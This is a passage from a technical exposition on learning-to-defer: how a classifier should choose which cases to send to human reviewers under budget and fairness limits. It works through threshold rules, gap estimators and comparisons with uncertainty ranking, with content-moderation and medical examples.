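The error is in the last step of the proof. Okati and colleagues define a policy as a yes-or-no choice for each $x$, but in the proof they allow any value between 0 and 1 and then solve the penalised problem case by case. With the penalty $t$, this problem can have many solutions, and the strict cut-off is only one of them. Minimising $D$ still gives the correct lowest loss, which is $(1-b)/2$ in the example of Charusaie and Samadi, but a solution of the penalised problem may not achieve that loss. The training algorithm of Okati and colleagues avoids this error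 because it sorts the cases and fills the budget in that order.

Randomness isn't essential either. Charusaie and Samadi point out that, with continuous features, one can defer the cases in a region of the feature space that contains exactly a share $b$ of them, for the same loss of $(1-b)/2$. A platform could also defer the tied posts whose ID numbers end in certain digits. The knapsack problem arises for a yes-or-no rule on features only when single feature values cover many cases.

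### The Neyman–Pearson lemma and further constraints

Hypothesis testing uses the same kind of rule. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson considered an observation $x$ that comes from one of two distributions, with densities $p_0$ and $p_1$. A test rejects $p_0$ with probability $T(x)$. They looked for the test that rejects $p_0$ most often when $x$ comes from $p_1$, while rejecting it with probability at most $\alpha$ when $x$ comes from $p_0$. By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, the best test rejects $p_0$ when the likelihood ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ is above some number $k$ and doesn't reject it when the ratio is below $k$. At exactly $k$, the test may have to randomise to reach $\alpha$.

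Write $p(x)$ for the density of cases. The two problems then line up as follows.

| | Hypothesis test | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | $\int T(x)\,p_1(x)\,dx$ | $\int \pi(x)\,g(x)\,p(x)\,dx$ |
| Subject to | $\int T(x)\,p_0(x)\,dx \le \alpha$ | $\int \pi(x)\,p(x)\,dx \le b$ |
| Apply the cut-off to | $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ | $g(x)$ |

A density is never negative, so a statistician loses nothing by using all of $\alpha$ and needs no floor at zero.

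Charusaie and Samadi generalise the lemma to more than two options and several constraints. For each case, their system either gives one of the possible labels or defers. Each of these options has a score for the objective and a score for each constraint. In Theorem 4.1, they assume that the limits are not at the very edge of what any system can achieve, and prove that the best system multiplies each constraint score by a fixed weight, subtracts the results from the objective score, and picks the option with the highest total, with a suitable rule for ties. They also prove, under the same assumption, that every optimal system that meets the limits exactly has this form, except perhaps on a set of cases with probability zero.

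Under 0-1 loss, the objective score of a label is the probability that the label is right, and the score of deferring is the probability that the human is right. A review budget subtracts a penalty from only the score of deferring. This gives the threshold rule again, with the system deferring when the human's probability of being right exceeds the model's by more than the penalty.

A fairness limit such as demographic parity adds a second price. Suppose that a platform removes posts from group 1 more often than posts from group 0 and has to narrow the difference. Applied to this limit together with a review budget, the theorem says to defer when

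$$g(x) - k\,s\,\big[P(h = 1 \mid x) - m(x)\big] > t.$$

Here $m(x)$ is 1 if the model would remove the post and 0 if not, $P(h = 1 \mid x)$ is the probability that a reviewer would remove it, and $k$ is the weight on the fairness limit. For a post from group 1, $s$ is 1 divided by that group's share of posts. For a post from group 0, it is −1 divided by that group's share. The bracketed expression is how much a review raises the chance of removal.

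Suppose that the groups are the same size, so that $s$ is 2 or −2, and that $k = 0.02$. A post has a gap of 0.08. The model would remove it, and a reviewer would remove it half the time, so the bracket is −0.5. The post's score is $0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$ if it comes from group 1 and $0.08 - 0.02 = 0.06$ if it comes from group 0. With a cut-off of 0.09, the post goes to a reviewer only if it comes from group 1, although the gap is the same in both cases.

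The model's decisions change as well. With $k = 0.02$, the model should remove a post from group 1 only if the probability of a violation exceeds 0.52, and a post from group 0 only if it exceeds 0.48. An organisation therefore can't settle the model's decisions first and add a fair deferral rule afterwards. It can work in that order if the review budget is the only constraint and the classifier may be any function of the features. Charusaie and Samadi show that the best classifier is then the same as without reviewers.

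Under other fairness limits, the penalty applies to different decisions. *Equality of opportunity*, for example, compares how often the system gives a positive decision to members of each group whose true label is positive. The penalty then applies only to correct positive decisions, and the platform has to estimate how likely a reviewer is to remove a post that really breaks the rules.

With one constraint, a program can find the constraint's weight by searching along a function that only moves in one direction as the weight rises. With several, the algorithm of Charusaie and Samadi searches exhaustively over combinations of weights. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants that includes human predictions of reoffending for 1,000 cases. It produced smaller disparities between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, though they note that it may not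 be more accurate if disparity is not a concern.

### The same rule for scarce treatments

A health service with too few treatments for its patients has the same problem. Patients correspond to cases, treatments to reviews, and the average effect of treatment on patients with the same features to the gap. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (Sarvet, Laurendeau and Stensrud, 2024) gives the standard solution, citing a 1957 paper by George Dantzig. This solution is the complete rule above, with the same quantile, floor at zero and probability for patients at the cut-off.

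Under this rule, patients at high risk may have to wait if treatment would do little for them, just as reviewers may not see the posts the model gets wrong most often. *A Machine Learning Method for Allocating Scarce COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibodies* compares usual care with allocation by the estimated reduction in hospitalisation risk. A weakened immune system was among the top five variables behind usual-care decisions but mattered relatively little in allocation by estimated benefit. The comparison covers only hospitalisation, and a clinic that also counted deaths might rank patients differently.

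The closest medical parallel to deferral is a service that can contact only some patients, while the rest carry on as before. Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy (2024), in *Intervention effects based on potential benefit*, study this case for two possible treatments. They score each patient by multiplying the probability that the patient would otherwise get the worse treatment by how much worse it is. If the service can contact a share $\delta$ of patients, it should contact those who score above the $(1-\delta)$-quantile.

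Levis and colleagues also show that being unable to contact everyone loses the service at most $(1-\delta)$ times the quantile on average, since nobody it leaves out has a higher score. By the same argument, a limit on deferral raises the average loss per case by at most $(1-b)\,t$. In the example with three kinds of post, the bound is $0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.06$. The actual increase is 0.03, because unlimited reviews would save 0.11 and reviews within the budget save 0.08. A manager who knows only the budget and the cut-off can therefore tell when hiring more reviewers would achieve little.

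Ties cause trouble here too. Levis and colleagues use a strict cut-off and assume that the quantile is unique, but a unique quantile doesn't rule out ties. For example, if every patient has the same score, the quantile is unique and the service contacts nobody. Montoya, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, state the condition missing from Theorem 3, that no group of patients may score exactly at the cut-off. When a group does, Montoya and colleagues use the randomised rule.

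Their data contain many ties. In a trial in Kenya, 1,189 people starting HIV treatment received either 400 shillings for each on-time clinic visit or standard education and counselling. The estimated effect of the payments depended only on whether a person worked for wages, whether they were self-employed, and whether they walked more than five kilometres to the clinic. These three yes-or-no variables gave eight groups, and the payments raised the estimated chance of treatment success by 7 to 25 percentage points, depending on the group. The group with the smallest effect contained 21.7% of participants. If 90% of people can receive payments, everyone in the other seven groups (78.3% of participants) gets them, and each person in the last group gets them with probability $(0.90 - 0.783)/0.217$, or about 0.54. Across limits from 10% to 90%, the rule gave between 4.79% and 36.59% of participants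 a probability instead of a definite answer.

The trial also illustrates how little a ranking gains when the effects are similar. Estimated treatment success rose from 66.55% with no payments to 77.20% with payments for everyone. If the rule had picked out the people who gained most, success would have risen quickly as the budget grew and then levelled off. Montoya and colleagues found no significant difference from the straight line that random allocation would produce, though the estimates are uncertain enough that a modest advantage could still exist. Charusaie and Samadi's example has a perfectly straight budget curve because every case has the same gap, so it makes no difference which ones a reviewer sees.

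A cut-off meets a limit only on average. Sarvet and colleagues argue that this doesn't describe a hospital with a fixed number of ventilators, where whether a patient gets one depends on who else needs one. They study rules that rank everyone in a group and treat people in order until the supply runs out, much like the sorted rule, and find conditions under which the two approaches agree as the group grows. They also point out that a cut-off depends on the mix of patients. A rule that looks at one patient at a time can meet a 10% limit for every mix only if it gives no patient more than a 10% chance of treatment. A moderation team that sets its cut-off using posts from ordinary days will send too many posts to reviewers if an election brings a lasting rise in posts with large gaps.

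All these rules assume that the planner knows the effects. In *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules Under Capacity Constraints*, Sunada and Izumi (2025) show that when a planner must treat a fixed share of people, ranking them by *estimated* effects is still optimal on average in large samples if the planner's utility changes smoothly with the unknown parameters, as it does when the planner cares about the average outcome. This ranking generally isn't optimal if the utility has kinks. For example, a planner who fears that the new population differs from the one in the data may give weight to the worst plausible outcome, which creates a kink where that outcome reaches the lowest possible score and can't get any worse. It is then better to average utility over the remaining uncertainty about the parameters before choosing whom to treat. In their simulations, this method also did substantially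 better in small samples with a smooth utility, so a platform with few past reviews may do worse by ranking posts on its best estimates alone.

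## Estimating the gap before the human has seen the case

The sorted rule and the threshold rule both need the gap on a case before anyone reviews it. *Cascades*, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one, have the same difficulty. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that running the larger model on every input to decide when to use it defeats the purpose. The platform therefore has to predict the gap from a post's features, using past posts for which it knows the model's decision, a reviewer's decision and the right answer.

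### What past cases show

Under 0-1 loss, the realised gap on a past post is 1, 0 or −1, so a gap of 0.30 can only be an average. If, on one kind of post, only the reviewer is right 45% of the time, only the model is right 15% of the time, and both are right or both are wrong the other 40%, the average gap is $0.45 - 0.15 = 0.30$.

Someone who knew the realised gaps in advance would defer only the 45% of posts where this avoids a mistake, and so prevent 0.45 mistakes per post. A rule that uses only the features can't distinguish between the posts, so at best it defers all of them and prevents 0.30 mistakes per post. Sorting past posts by their realised gaps therefore makes deferral look more useful than it can be on new posts.

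The realised gaps also vary a lot from post to post. Their variance is the share of posts on which exactly one of the model and the human is right, minus the square of the expected gap, here $0.60 - 0.09 = 0.51$. With 100 past posts of this kind, the average realised gap has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish a gap of 0.30 from zero, but not reliably from 0.20.

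If the model and the reviewer made the same decision, the realised gap is zero whatever the right answer was. A platform that needs only the gap therefore has to establish the right answer only for posts on which they disagreed. That answer has to come from a source other than the reviewer, such as a panel. If the platform recorded the reviewer's decision as the right answer, the reviewer's loss would automatically be zero on every post.

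Another defect of ordinary records is that they contain reviewers' decisions only on posts the platform deferred. A platform that never defers copies of known spam adverts has no evidence of how reviewers would handle them. It can get that evidence by sending reviewers a small random sample of all posts, though this uses some of the review budget.

### Three estimators

The platform can fit two separate models, one to predict the probability that the classifier errs on a post and one to predict the probability that a reviewer errs, and then subtract the second probability from the first. Charusaie and Samadi's Algorithm 1 uses this approach. It estimates the probability of each label and the probability that the human's decision matches the label, then uses a separate validation set to find the weight on the budget or fairness limit.

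Only the model of human error needs reviewers' decisions, which are usually scarce. The model of the classifier's error can use any post with a known label, as long as the classifier did not train on it. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, call it unrealistic to expect a human expert to go through a whole modern dataset. They compare fitting everything on a small set of cases with human decisions to fitting the classifier first on a large set without them. If the best possible classifier is among those the learner can choose from, fitting it on the large set can give a better error bound. However, the number of cases with human decisions needed to bring the error within $\epsilon$ of the best grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ either way. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes more than four times as many human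 decisions, however many other labels the platform has.

With subtraction, the errors of the two models can add up. If each estimated probability is within 0.03 of the truth, the estimated gap may be wrong by up to 0.06.

**Direct regression on the realised gap.** The platform computes the realised gap $d$ for every past post and fits a function $f(x)$ to these values by least squares. The values are only −1, 0 and 1, but the regression still aims at the right quantity, because

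$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - d)^2 \,\big|\, x\big] = (f(x) - g(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d \mid x).$$

The choice of $f$ affects only the first term, which is smallest when $f(x) = g(x)$. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes this regression with the opposite sign, subtracting the expert's correctness from the model's.

Regressing the gap directly can be easier than modeling each error rate separately when the model and the reviewer have trouble with the same posts. If a blurry image raises both error rates by 0.20, the gap stays the same, so the direct regression doesn't need to account for blur, while two separate models would each have to learn its effect. But the direct regression can only use past posts that have a reviewer's decision.

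For a cascade, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* suggests a finer target, the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. People don't usually give probabilities with their decisions, but a platform with several reviewers' decisions on the same post could use the share that were right instead.

Both estimators depend on predicting where reviewers go wrong. If the features don't predict this, the estimated human error is the same for every case, and cases are ranked by the model's error alone. The cascade paper warns of the same outcome when the larger model's outputs are hard to predict.

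**A classifier trained on "defer" labels.** The platform labels a past post "defer" if the reviewer was right and the model was wrong, and "keep" otherwise. It then trains a classifier to predict the label from the post's features, and defers the new posts with the highest scores. Okati and colleagues fit their policy for new cases to similar defer-or-keep labels. Any standard classification software can do the training, and the platform doesn't need to keep the model's and reviewer's losses once it has computed the labels.

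| Estimator | Past data it needs | What it estimates under 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Right answers on many cases, reviewers' decisions on some of them | Each error probability, and so the gap |
| Direct regression | A reviewer's decision on every case, and the right answer wherever the reviewer and the model disagreed | The gap |
| Classifier on "defer" labels | A defer-or-keep label on every case | The probability that only the reviewer is right |

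The probability that only the reviewer is right overstates the gap, because it leaves out the cases where only the model is right and a review does harm.

### Why "defer" labels are not enough

Charusaie and Samadi prove in Proposition F.2 that no amount of data with such labels is enough to find the best deferral rule. In their first example, the budget is unlimited and the features carry no information about who is right. Suppose the same model could work with either of two groups of reviewers.

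| | Reliable reviewers | Unreliable reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only the reviewer right | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 2/3 |
| Share of cases with the label "defer" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average loss if reviewers decide every case | 0 | 2/3 |
| Average loss if the model decides every case | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The platform should defer every case to the reliable reviewers and none to the unreliable ones. But a random third of cases are labeled "defer" for each group, so a classifier trained on the labels learns the same rule for both.

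The paper gives the wrong loss for one of the two possible mistakes. It lists 2/3 for both, but withholding every case from the reliable reviewers raises the loss only from 0 to 1/3. Sending every case to the unreliable reviewers does raise it from 1/3 to 2/3.

The proof then covers other ways of labelling the cases that the model and the reviewer both get right or both get wrong, since deferring those cases doesn't change the loss. The same slip occurs when the label is "defer" whenever the model is wrong, and when it is "defer" whenever the reviewer is right. The printed 2/3 is correct for both mistakes only when the label is "defer" on every case except those that only the model gets right.

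The conclusion holds despite the error. In the first example, changing the reliable group even reproduces the printed figures, if the model and the reviewer are both right on a third of cases, both wrong on a third, and only the reviewer is right on the remaining third. Deferring everything then gives a loss of 1/3, and deferring nothing gives 2/3.

An obvious remedy is to drop the cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Write $D(x)$ for the share of cases on which exactly one of them is right, and $q(x)$ for the share of those on which it is the reviewer. The gap is

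$$g(x) = D(x)\,\big(2q(x) - 1\big).$$

A classifier trained on the remaining cases estimates $q(x)$. The gap is positive exactly when $q(x)$ is above 1/2, so this classifier gets the sign of the gap right, which would solve the example above and is all that's needed when the budget is unlimited.

With a limited budget, the platform also needs the size of the gap, which depends on $D(x)$. If the model and the reviewer disagree about 10% of adverts, and the reviewer is always right when they do, the gap is 0.10. If they disagree about 60% of sarcastic posts, and the reviewer is right in three-quarters of those cases, the gap is $0.60 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.30$. Ranking by $q$ puts the adverts first, although reviewing a sarcastic post prevents three times as many mistakes on average. To correct the ranking, the platform can estimate how often the two disagree and multiply that rate by the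 difference between the reviewer's and the model's chances of being right when they do.

Dropping cases gives the gap the right sign only under 0-1 loss. Suppose a missed threat has a loss of 20 and a wrongly deleted joke has a loss of 1. On ten disputed posts, the reviewer catches one threat the model missed but deletes nine jokes the model would have left up. The average realised gap is $(20 - 9)/10 = 1.1$, so the posts are worth reviewing, even though the model was right on nine of them. To get the sign right, training has to weight each post by the size of its realised gap.

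Cases with a realised gap of zero matter again once each review carries a penalty. With a penalty of $t$, deferring a case with realised gap $d$ gains $d - t$, so reviewing a case that both the model and the human get right loses $t$. Training can account for this by giving cases with a gap of 1 a weight of $1 - t$ towards deferral, cases with a gap of 0 a weight of $t$ towards keeping, and cases with a gap of −1 a weight of $1 + t$ towards keeping. With a penalty of 0.20, the adverts have a weight of $0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08$ for deferral and $0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.18$ against. The sarcastic posts have $0.45 \times 0.80 = 0.36$ for and $0.40 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 1.20 = 0.26$ against. The classifier therefore defers only the sarcastic posts, which is correct for this penalty, but it must be retrained if the budget changes.

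### When reviewers give different answers

Reviewers often disagree about the same post, and it is tempting to simplify the data by recording only their average answer. Proposition 1 of Okati and colleagues shows that this gives the wrong human loss under squared error. If $\mu(x)$ is the average human answer to cases with features $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h - y)^2 \,\big|\, x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(x) - y)^2 \,\big|\, x\big] + \mathrm{Var}(h \mid x).$$

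The left side is the expected loss of the one reviewer who will get the case. Using the average answer leaves out the variance, so it understates the human loss, and the error grows as reviewers disagree more.

Estimating human loss from the moderators' average answer can change which posts the platform defers. Suppose the right severity score is 3 for every post. On controversial posts, half the moderators say 2 and half say 4, so a moderator's expected loss is 1, and the model's is 0.5. On routine posts, every moderator says 3, and the model's expected loss is 0.4. The true gaps are −0.5 and 0.4, so the platform should review only the routine posts. If it uses the average answer, human loss appears to be zero on both kinds of post, the gaps appear to be 0.5 and 0.4, and the platform reviews the controversial posts first.

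Majority votes cause a similar error under 0-1 loss. If 60% of moderators judge a post correctly, the majority of a large panel will almost always be right, but the single moderator who reviews the post will be wrong 40% of the time. When a dataset has several answers to each case, Okati and colleagues say to use all of them to estimate the average human loss. This means calculating the loss of each answer and then averaging the losses.

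The equation assumes that a reviewer's answer is unrelated to the label once the features are fixed. Okati and colleagues make this assumption by drawing the human answer from a distribution that depends only on the features. The assumption fails when reviewers know something relevant that the model doesn't. Suppose that the right score for a remark is 2 or 4 with equal probability, depending on an event off the platform, and that every moderator knows about the event and answers correctly. The actual human loss is zero, but the average answer is 3, which has a loss of 1, so averaging *overstates* the human loss. In general, the right side of the equation also needs $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y \mid x)$, which is negative when reviewers have useful extra information.

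For the same reason, a platform should directly estimate how often reviewers make the right decision on a kind of post. It shouldn't estimate separately how often reviewers remove such posts and how often the posts break the rules, and then combine the two rates as if they were independent. If both rates are 50%, assuming independence gives an accuracy of 50%, even though reviewers might be right every time.

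### How much errors in the estimates can cost

Suppose that every estimated gap $\hat g_i$ is within $e$ of the true gap $g_i$. Let $S^*$ be the set that the sorted rule picks from the true gaps and $\hat S$ the set it picks from the estimates. Then

$$\sum_{i \in \hat S} g_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in \hat S} \hat g_i - ke \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in S^*} \hat g_i - ke \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in S^*} g_i - 2ke.$$

The outer steps replace true gaps with estimates and back, and each changes the sum by at most $e$ per deferred case. The middle step holds because no set within the budget has a larger sum of estimated gaps than $\hat S$. The total loss is therefore at most $2ke$ higher than if the true gaps were known. With 200 reviews and estimates within 0.05 of the true gaps, the platform makes at most 20 more mistakes on average, regardless of batch size.

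Errors on cases in both sets cancel, so the bound is usually loose. If the two sets are the same size and differ in $r$ cases, the extra loss is at most $2re$. Suppose the platform reviews three of the eight cases from earlier, and overestimates E's gap as 0.20 and underestimates H's as 0.15. It then defers B, C and E instead of B, C and H. The general bound is $2 \times 3 \times 0.05 = 0.30$, the sharper one is 0.10, and the actual extra loss is 0.05. The extra loss can equal the sharper bound. If the true gaps of two cases are 0.20 and 0.10 but both estimates are 0.15, choosing the one with the smaller gap adds 0.10 to the loss.

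Estimates that are accurate *on average* give much less protection, because sorting by estimated gap tends to select cases whose gaps are overestimated. Suppose every post has a true gap of 0.10, and the estimates are 0.05 too high for half the posts and 0.05 too low for the rest. A platform that reviews 2% of posts will choose only posts with an estimate of 0.15, and will expect to prevent 50% more mistakes than it does. The selection does no harm here because all the posts are equally worth reviewing, but the forecast could lead a manager to hire too many reviewers.

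### When the right order is enough

If reviewers have time for $k$ cases and at least $k$ gaps are positive, only the order of the estimates matters, so a score that puts cases in the right order works as well as the gap itself. For example, doubling every estimate or adding 0.30 to each leaves the top $k$ unchanged.

Other decisions need *calibrated* estimates, meaning that cases with an estimated gap of 0.10 have an actual average gap of 0.10. A platform that may leave reviews unused has to know where the gap reaches zero, or where it falls below the cost of a review. One that moves reviewers between images and text has to compare cut-offs from two systems. A platform under a fairness limit adds a penalty to the gap, so the two have to be in the same units.

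Estimating the two errors separately requires calibration even if only the order of the gaps matters. Suppose the model's error probability is 0.40 on slang and 0.10 on adverts, and the reviewer's is 0.30 on slang and 0.05 on adverts. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so slang should go first. Now suppose the model is overconfident and its estimated error probabilities are half what they should be, 0.20 and 0.05. These estimates still rank slang above adverts, but the estimated gaps become $0.20 - 0.30 = -0.10$ for slang and $0.05 - 0.05 = 0$ for adverts, so adverts would go first. Charusaie and Samadi say that post-processing methods such as theirs start from calibrated estimates of the scores.

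### Scores with a movable cut-off

An organisation whose budget changes from week to week needs a deferral rule it can adjust. Soen and colleagues note that methods with a fixed penalty per deferral may require training a new rule for each penalty tried. With a method that scores each case, the organisation can keep the scores and move the cut-off. The platform can set the cut-off from past posts, as it does for the threshold rule. If the budget is 2% of posts and the mix of cases doesn't change, a cut-off based on 10,000 past posts will typically select a share of future posts within about 0.14 percentage points of that target.

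Soen and colleagues learn such a score for a fixed model and a fixed expert. They give each past case a weight for the model and another for the expert, each equal to $\exp(-\text{loss}/\gamma)$, where the *temperature* $\gamma$ controls how strongly errors reduce the weight. With 0-1 loss and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weight is 1 for a correct decision and about 0.14 for an error. Each case then enters a new dataset twice, tagged "model" with the first weight and "expert" with the second. They train a scorer to predict the tag from the case's features. A low score means the features are more typical of cases the expert gets right than of cases the model gets right, so the cases with the lowest scores go to the expert.

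This is called *density-ratio estimation*, since the ideal score depends only on the ratio between the two weighted distributions of cases. The scorer needs the expert's decision and the right answer for every past case. Unlike direct regression, it needs the right answer even when the model and the expert agree, because both weights are 1 if their shared answer is right and lower if it is wrong. Changing the temperature requires retraining the scorer, but changing the budget only moves the cut-off.

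The ranking isn't quite a ranking by gap, however. Write $M$ and $H$ for the error probabilities of the model and the expert. Under 0-1 loss with equal temperatures, a perfectly trained scorer ranks cases by

$$\frac{1 - aM}{1 - aH}, \qquad a = 1 - e^{-1/\gamma},$$

and defers those with the lowest values. Take one case with $M = 0.50$ and $H = 0.30$ and another with $M = 0.25$ and $H = 0$. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.25, so the case with the perfect expert should go first. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the ratios are about 0.77 and 0.78, so the other case goes first.

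Soen and colleagues prove a related result for when the temperature is very low and training uses squared loss. Cases are then in effect ranked by the gap divided by the sum of the model's and the expert's accuracies, which favours cases that both find hard. In the example, this gives $0.20/1.20 \approx 0.17$ and $0.25/1.75 \approx 0.14$. The division never changes the sign of the gap, so it makes no difference when reviews are free and unlimited, but it can matter under a tight budget.

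A different version of the weights would rank cases exactly by gap, but computing them requires the expected losses, which are unknown. For 0-1 loss, Soen and colleagues also prove that their practical version can approach the best rule for any one deferral penalty, given a suitable pair of temperatures. The two temperatures must differ unless the penalty is zero. The guarantee holds for one cut-off at a time, so it doesn't cover moving the cut-off of a single scorer, which is the method's practical appeal.

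In their experiments, moving the cut-off still worked fairly well. They used small photographs from CIFAR-100 and medical images from MedMNIST, and in some tests they added wrong labels, made some classes rare or trained the expert mainly on certain classes. The methods performed similarly on clean data, and the density-ratio method came first or second in the corrupted settings. Direct regression on the realised gap beat it when some CIFAR-100 classes were rare and when the expert specialised in certain skin conditions, but failed badly with a specialised expert on the PathMNIST tissue images. Soen and colleagues suggest it may have overfitted. Estimating the expert's confidence separately and comparing it with the model's did significantly worse than the density-ratio method in most of the corrupted settings.

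These results don't show which estimator is best for human reviewers, because every expert was another neural network. A network always gives the same answer for the same image, and its mistakes may be easier to predict from the image than a tired moderator's.

*Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) also ranks cases by the expected benefit of delegating them, so the share of cases the model keeps can change without retraining. Ponomarev reports that the approach did better than existing methods on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of people's classifications of photographs. Those human classifications make the test a closer match to human review, although classifying everyday objects is much less ambiguous than moderating sarcasm.

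### Paying for reviewers' answers in training

All the estimators need some cases that reviewers have already answered, and collecting those answers takes reviewers' time. That time is separate from the review budget, though the same people may have to do both jobs. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of a certain kind of post, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.03 takes 100 answers, and a standard error of 0.01 takes 900. For 50 such kinds of posts, the totals are 5,000 and 45,000 answers. A team that can make 200 reviews a day would need 25 days for the first total and 225 days for the second, if it did no other work.

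With several reviewers, the usual training methods need even more human answers, because they ask every reviewer about every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train with fewer. The right label of each training case is already known, so the algorithm only has to choose which experts to ask. It keeps a list of the rules that could still turn out to be the best way to assign cases to experts. For each training case, it does the following:

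1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It measures how much the remaining rules differ in the part of their training loss that involves this expert. The more they differ, the more likely it is to buy the expert's answer, since an answer is of little use if all the rules treat the expert alike.
3. If it buys the answer, it stores it with a weight of 1 divided by the probability of buying it. An answer that had a one-in-six chance of purchase counts six times, which keeps the estimated losses unbiased.
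4. It removes the rules that now do clearly worse than the best one.

DeSalvo and colleagues report the same accuracy as the standard method with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, and larger reductions with more experts. Part of this reduction is automatic because the algorithm requests at most one answer per case, so with four experts it can't request more than a quarter of all the possible answers. It also counts the trained model as one of the experts, although a platform can get the model's answers almost for free.

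They also prove that the expected number of purchases can grow roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, rather than in proportion to it. This requires one of the available rules to fit the data perfectly and at least one expert to be right on every case. Neither is likely in content moderation, where some posts confuse everybody, but their bound is still favourable if the best rule's training loss is small.

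With a single reviewer, the only choice is which cases to ask about. Charusaie and colleagues design a method that queries the reviewer on selected cases to find out where they make mistakes, then learns a classifier and a deferral rule suited to that reviewer. In their example, a hospital wants software to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The hospital may have plenty of X-rays with known diagnoses, but it has to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its own radiologists before it can decide which X-rays to send them.

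## What the gap ranking gains over ranking by model uncertainty

To estimate the gap, a platform needs a record of reviewers' decisions and a way to predict where reviewers go wrong. *Uncertainty ranking* needs neither, because it sends reviewers the cases the model is most likely to get wrong, and a platform can often take that likelihood from the model's output.

Uncertainty ranking is a version of *Chow's rule*, the best policy for abstaining at a fixed penalty. Under 0-1 loss, the rule abstains when the probability of the most likely label is less than 1 minus the penalty. Setting the penalty so that the rule abstains on exactly $k$ cases is the same as deferring the $k$ cases where that probability is lowest.

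Some systems measure uncertainty by the *margin* between the two most likely labels, or by *entropy*, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, these measures rank cases in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability is from 1/2. With more labels, the rankings can differ.

### When the rankings agree and when they invert

Suppose the model's expected loss is higher on case $i$ than on case $j$, so uncertainty ranking puts $i$ first. Ranking by gap gives the same order only if

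$$H_i - H_j < M_i - M_j,$$

which means that the reviewer's loss rises by less than the model's from $j$ to $i$. This is always true if the reviewer does equally well on every case. It is also true if hard cases are harder for everyone but trouble the reviewer less. For example, if $H = 0.02 + 0.5M$, the gap is $0.5M - 0.02$, which rises with $M$. The two rankings then agree on the order, but uncertainty alone doesn't show where to stop. In this example, a reviewer does worse than the model wherever $M$ is below 0.04.

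The order inverts when the reviewer's loss rises faster than the model's. In the table of eight cases, the model's loss is 0.50 on D and 0.40 on B, but the reviewer's is 0.55 on D and 0.10 on B. With three reviews, four ways of choosing give these results:

| Deferred first | Cases | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | B, C, H | 1.60 |
| Lowest human loss | C, E, G | 1.95 |
| Random choice | Any three | 2.02 on average |
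| Highest model loss | D, A, B | 2.05 |

Uncertainty ranking does slightly worse than chance here because two of its three reviews go to cases that reviewers also find hard. Choosing the cases that reviewers find easiest wastes a review on G, which is just as easy for the model. The difference is usually smaller than in this table, where the model and the reviewer each get a quarter of the cases wrong about half the time.

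Unequal costs can reverse the order in which predictions should be reviewed, even if the reviewer is perfect. In Yu and colleagues' river study, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. At those costs, a perfect reviewer is worth the fee if a cool-water prediction has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or if a warm-water prediction has more than a 33% chance. Ranking by the probability of error would put many warm-water predictions ahead of cool-water ones that it would be far more useful to check.

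American courts face a similar choice of score. Judges in many states see a *risk score*, which predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a score that also counts what would happen if the judge imposed cash bail. A risk score treats people who would commit a crime only if released the same as people who would commit one with or without bail, although bail prevents crimes only in the first group. In preliminary results from a trial with about 7,000 arrests in Utah, the best rules under the new score were more lenient than those under the risk score.

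### How to measure a ranking

A budget curve compares rankings at every budget. To draw one, Soen and colleagues sort the cases by score, defer the first $k$ and compute the accuracy of the combined system for each $k$. For the eight cases, the total losses with exactly $k$ reviews are:

| Reviews | Gap | Uncertainty | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
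| 4 | 1.45 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The choice of ranking matters most when reviews are scarce, and with eight reviews it makes no difference. Uncertainty ranking assigns the first review to D, which raises the loss from 2.35 to 2.40.

The random curve is a straight line from the model's loss to the reviewer's. A ranking that only matches this line adds nothing, even if the combined system is much better than the model alone. Rankings can be compared at a given budget by the share of the possible improvement over random choice that each achieves. With three reviews, the perfect ranking improves on random choice by $2.02 - 1.60 = 0.42$. Choosing the cases with the lowest human loss achieves $0.07/0.42$, or 17%, and uncertainty ranking achieves −7%.

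On real data, researchers often sort cases by their realised gaps to draw the perfect curve. We can't expect any ranking based on features to match that curve, and even the best available one may fall far below it.

A platform can't evaluate a ranking with the estimates that produced it, because cases with overestimated gaps tend to rank higher. It should fit its estimates on one set of past cases, rank a second set, and add up the *realised* gaps of the top $k$ cases in the second set. The total is an unbiased measure of how much the ranking reduces loss, even if the estimates are poor.

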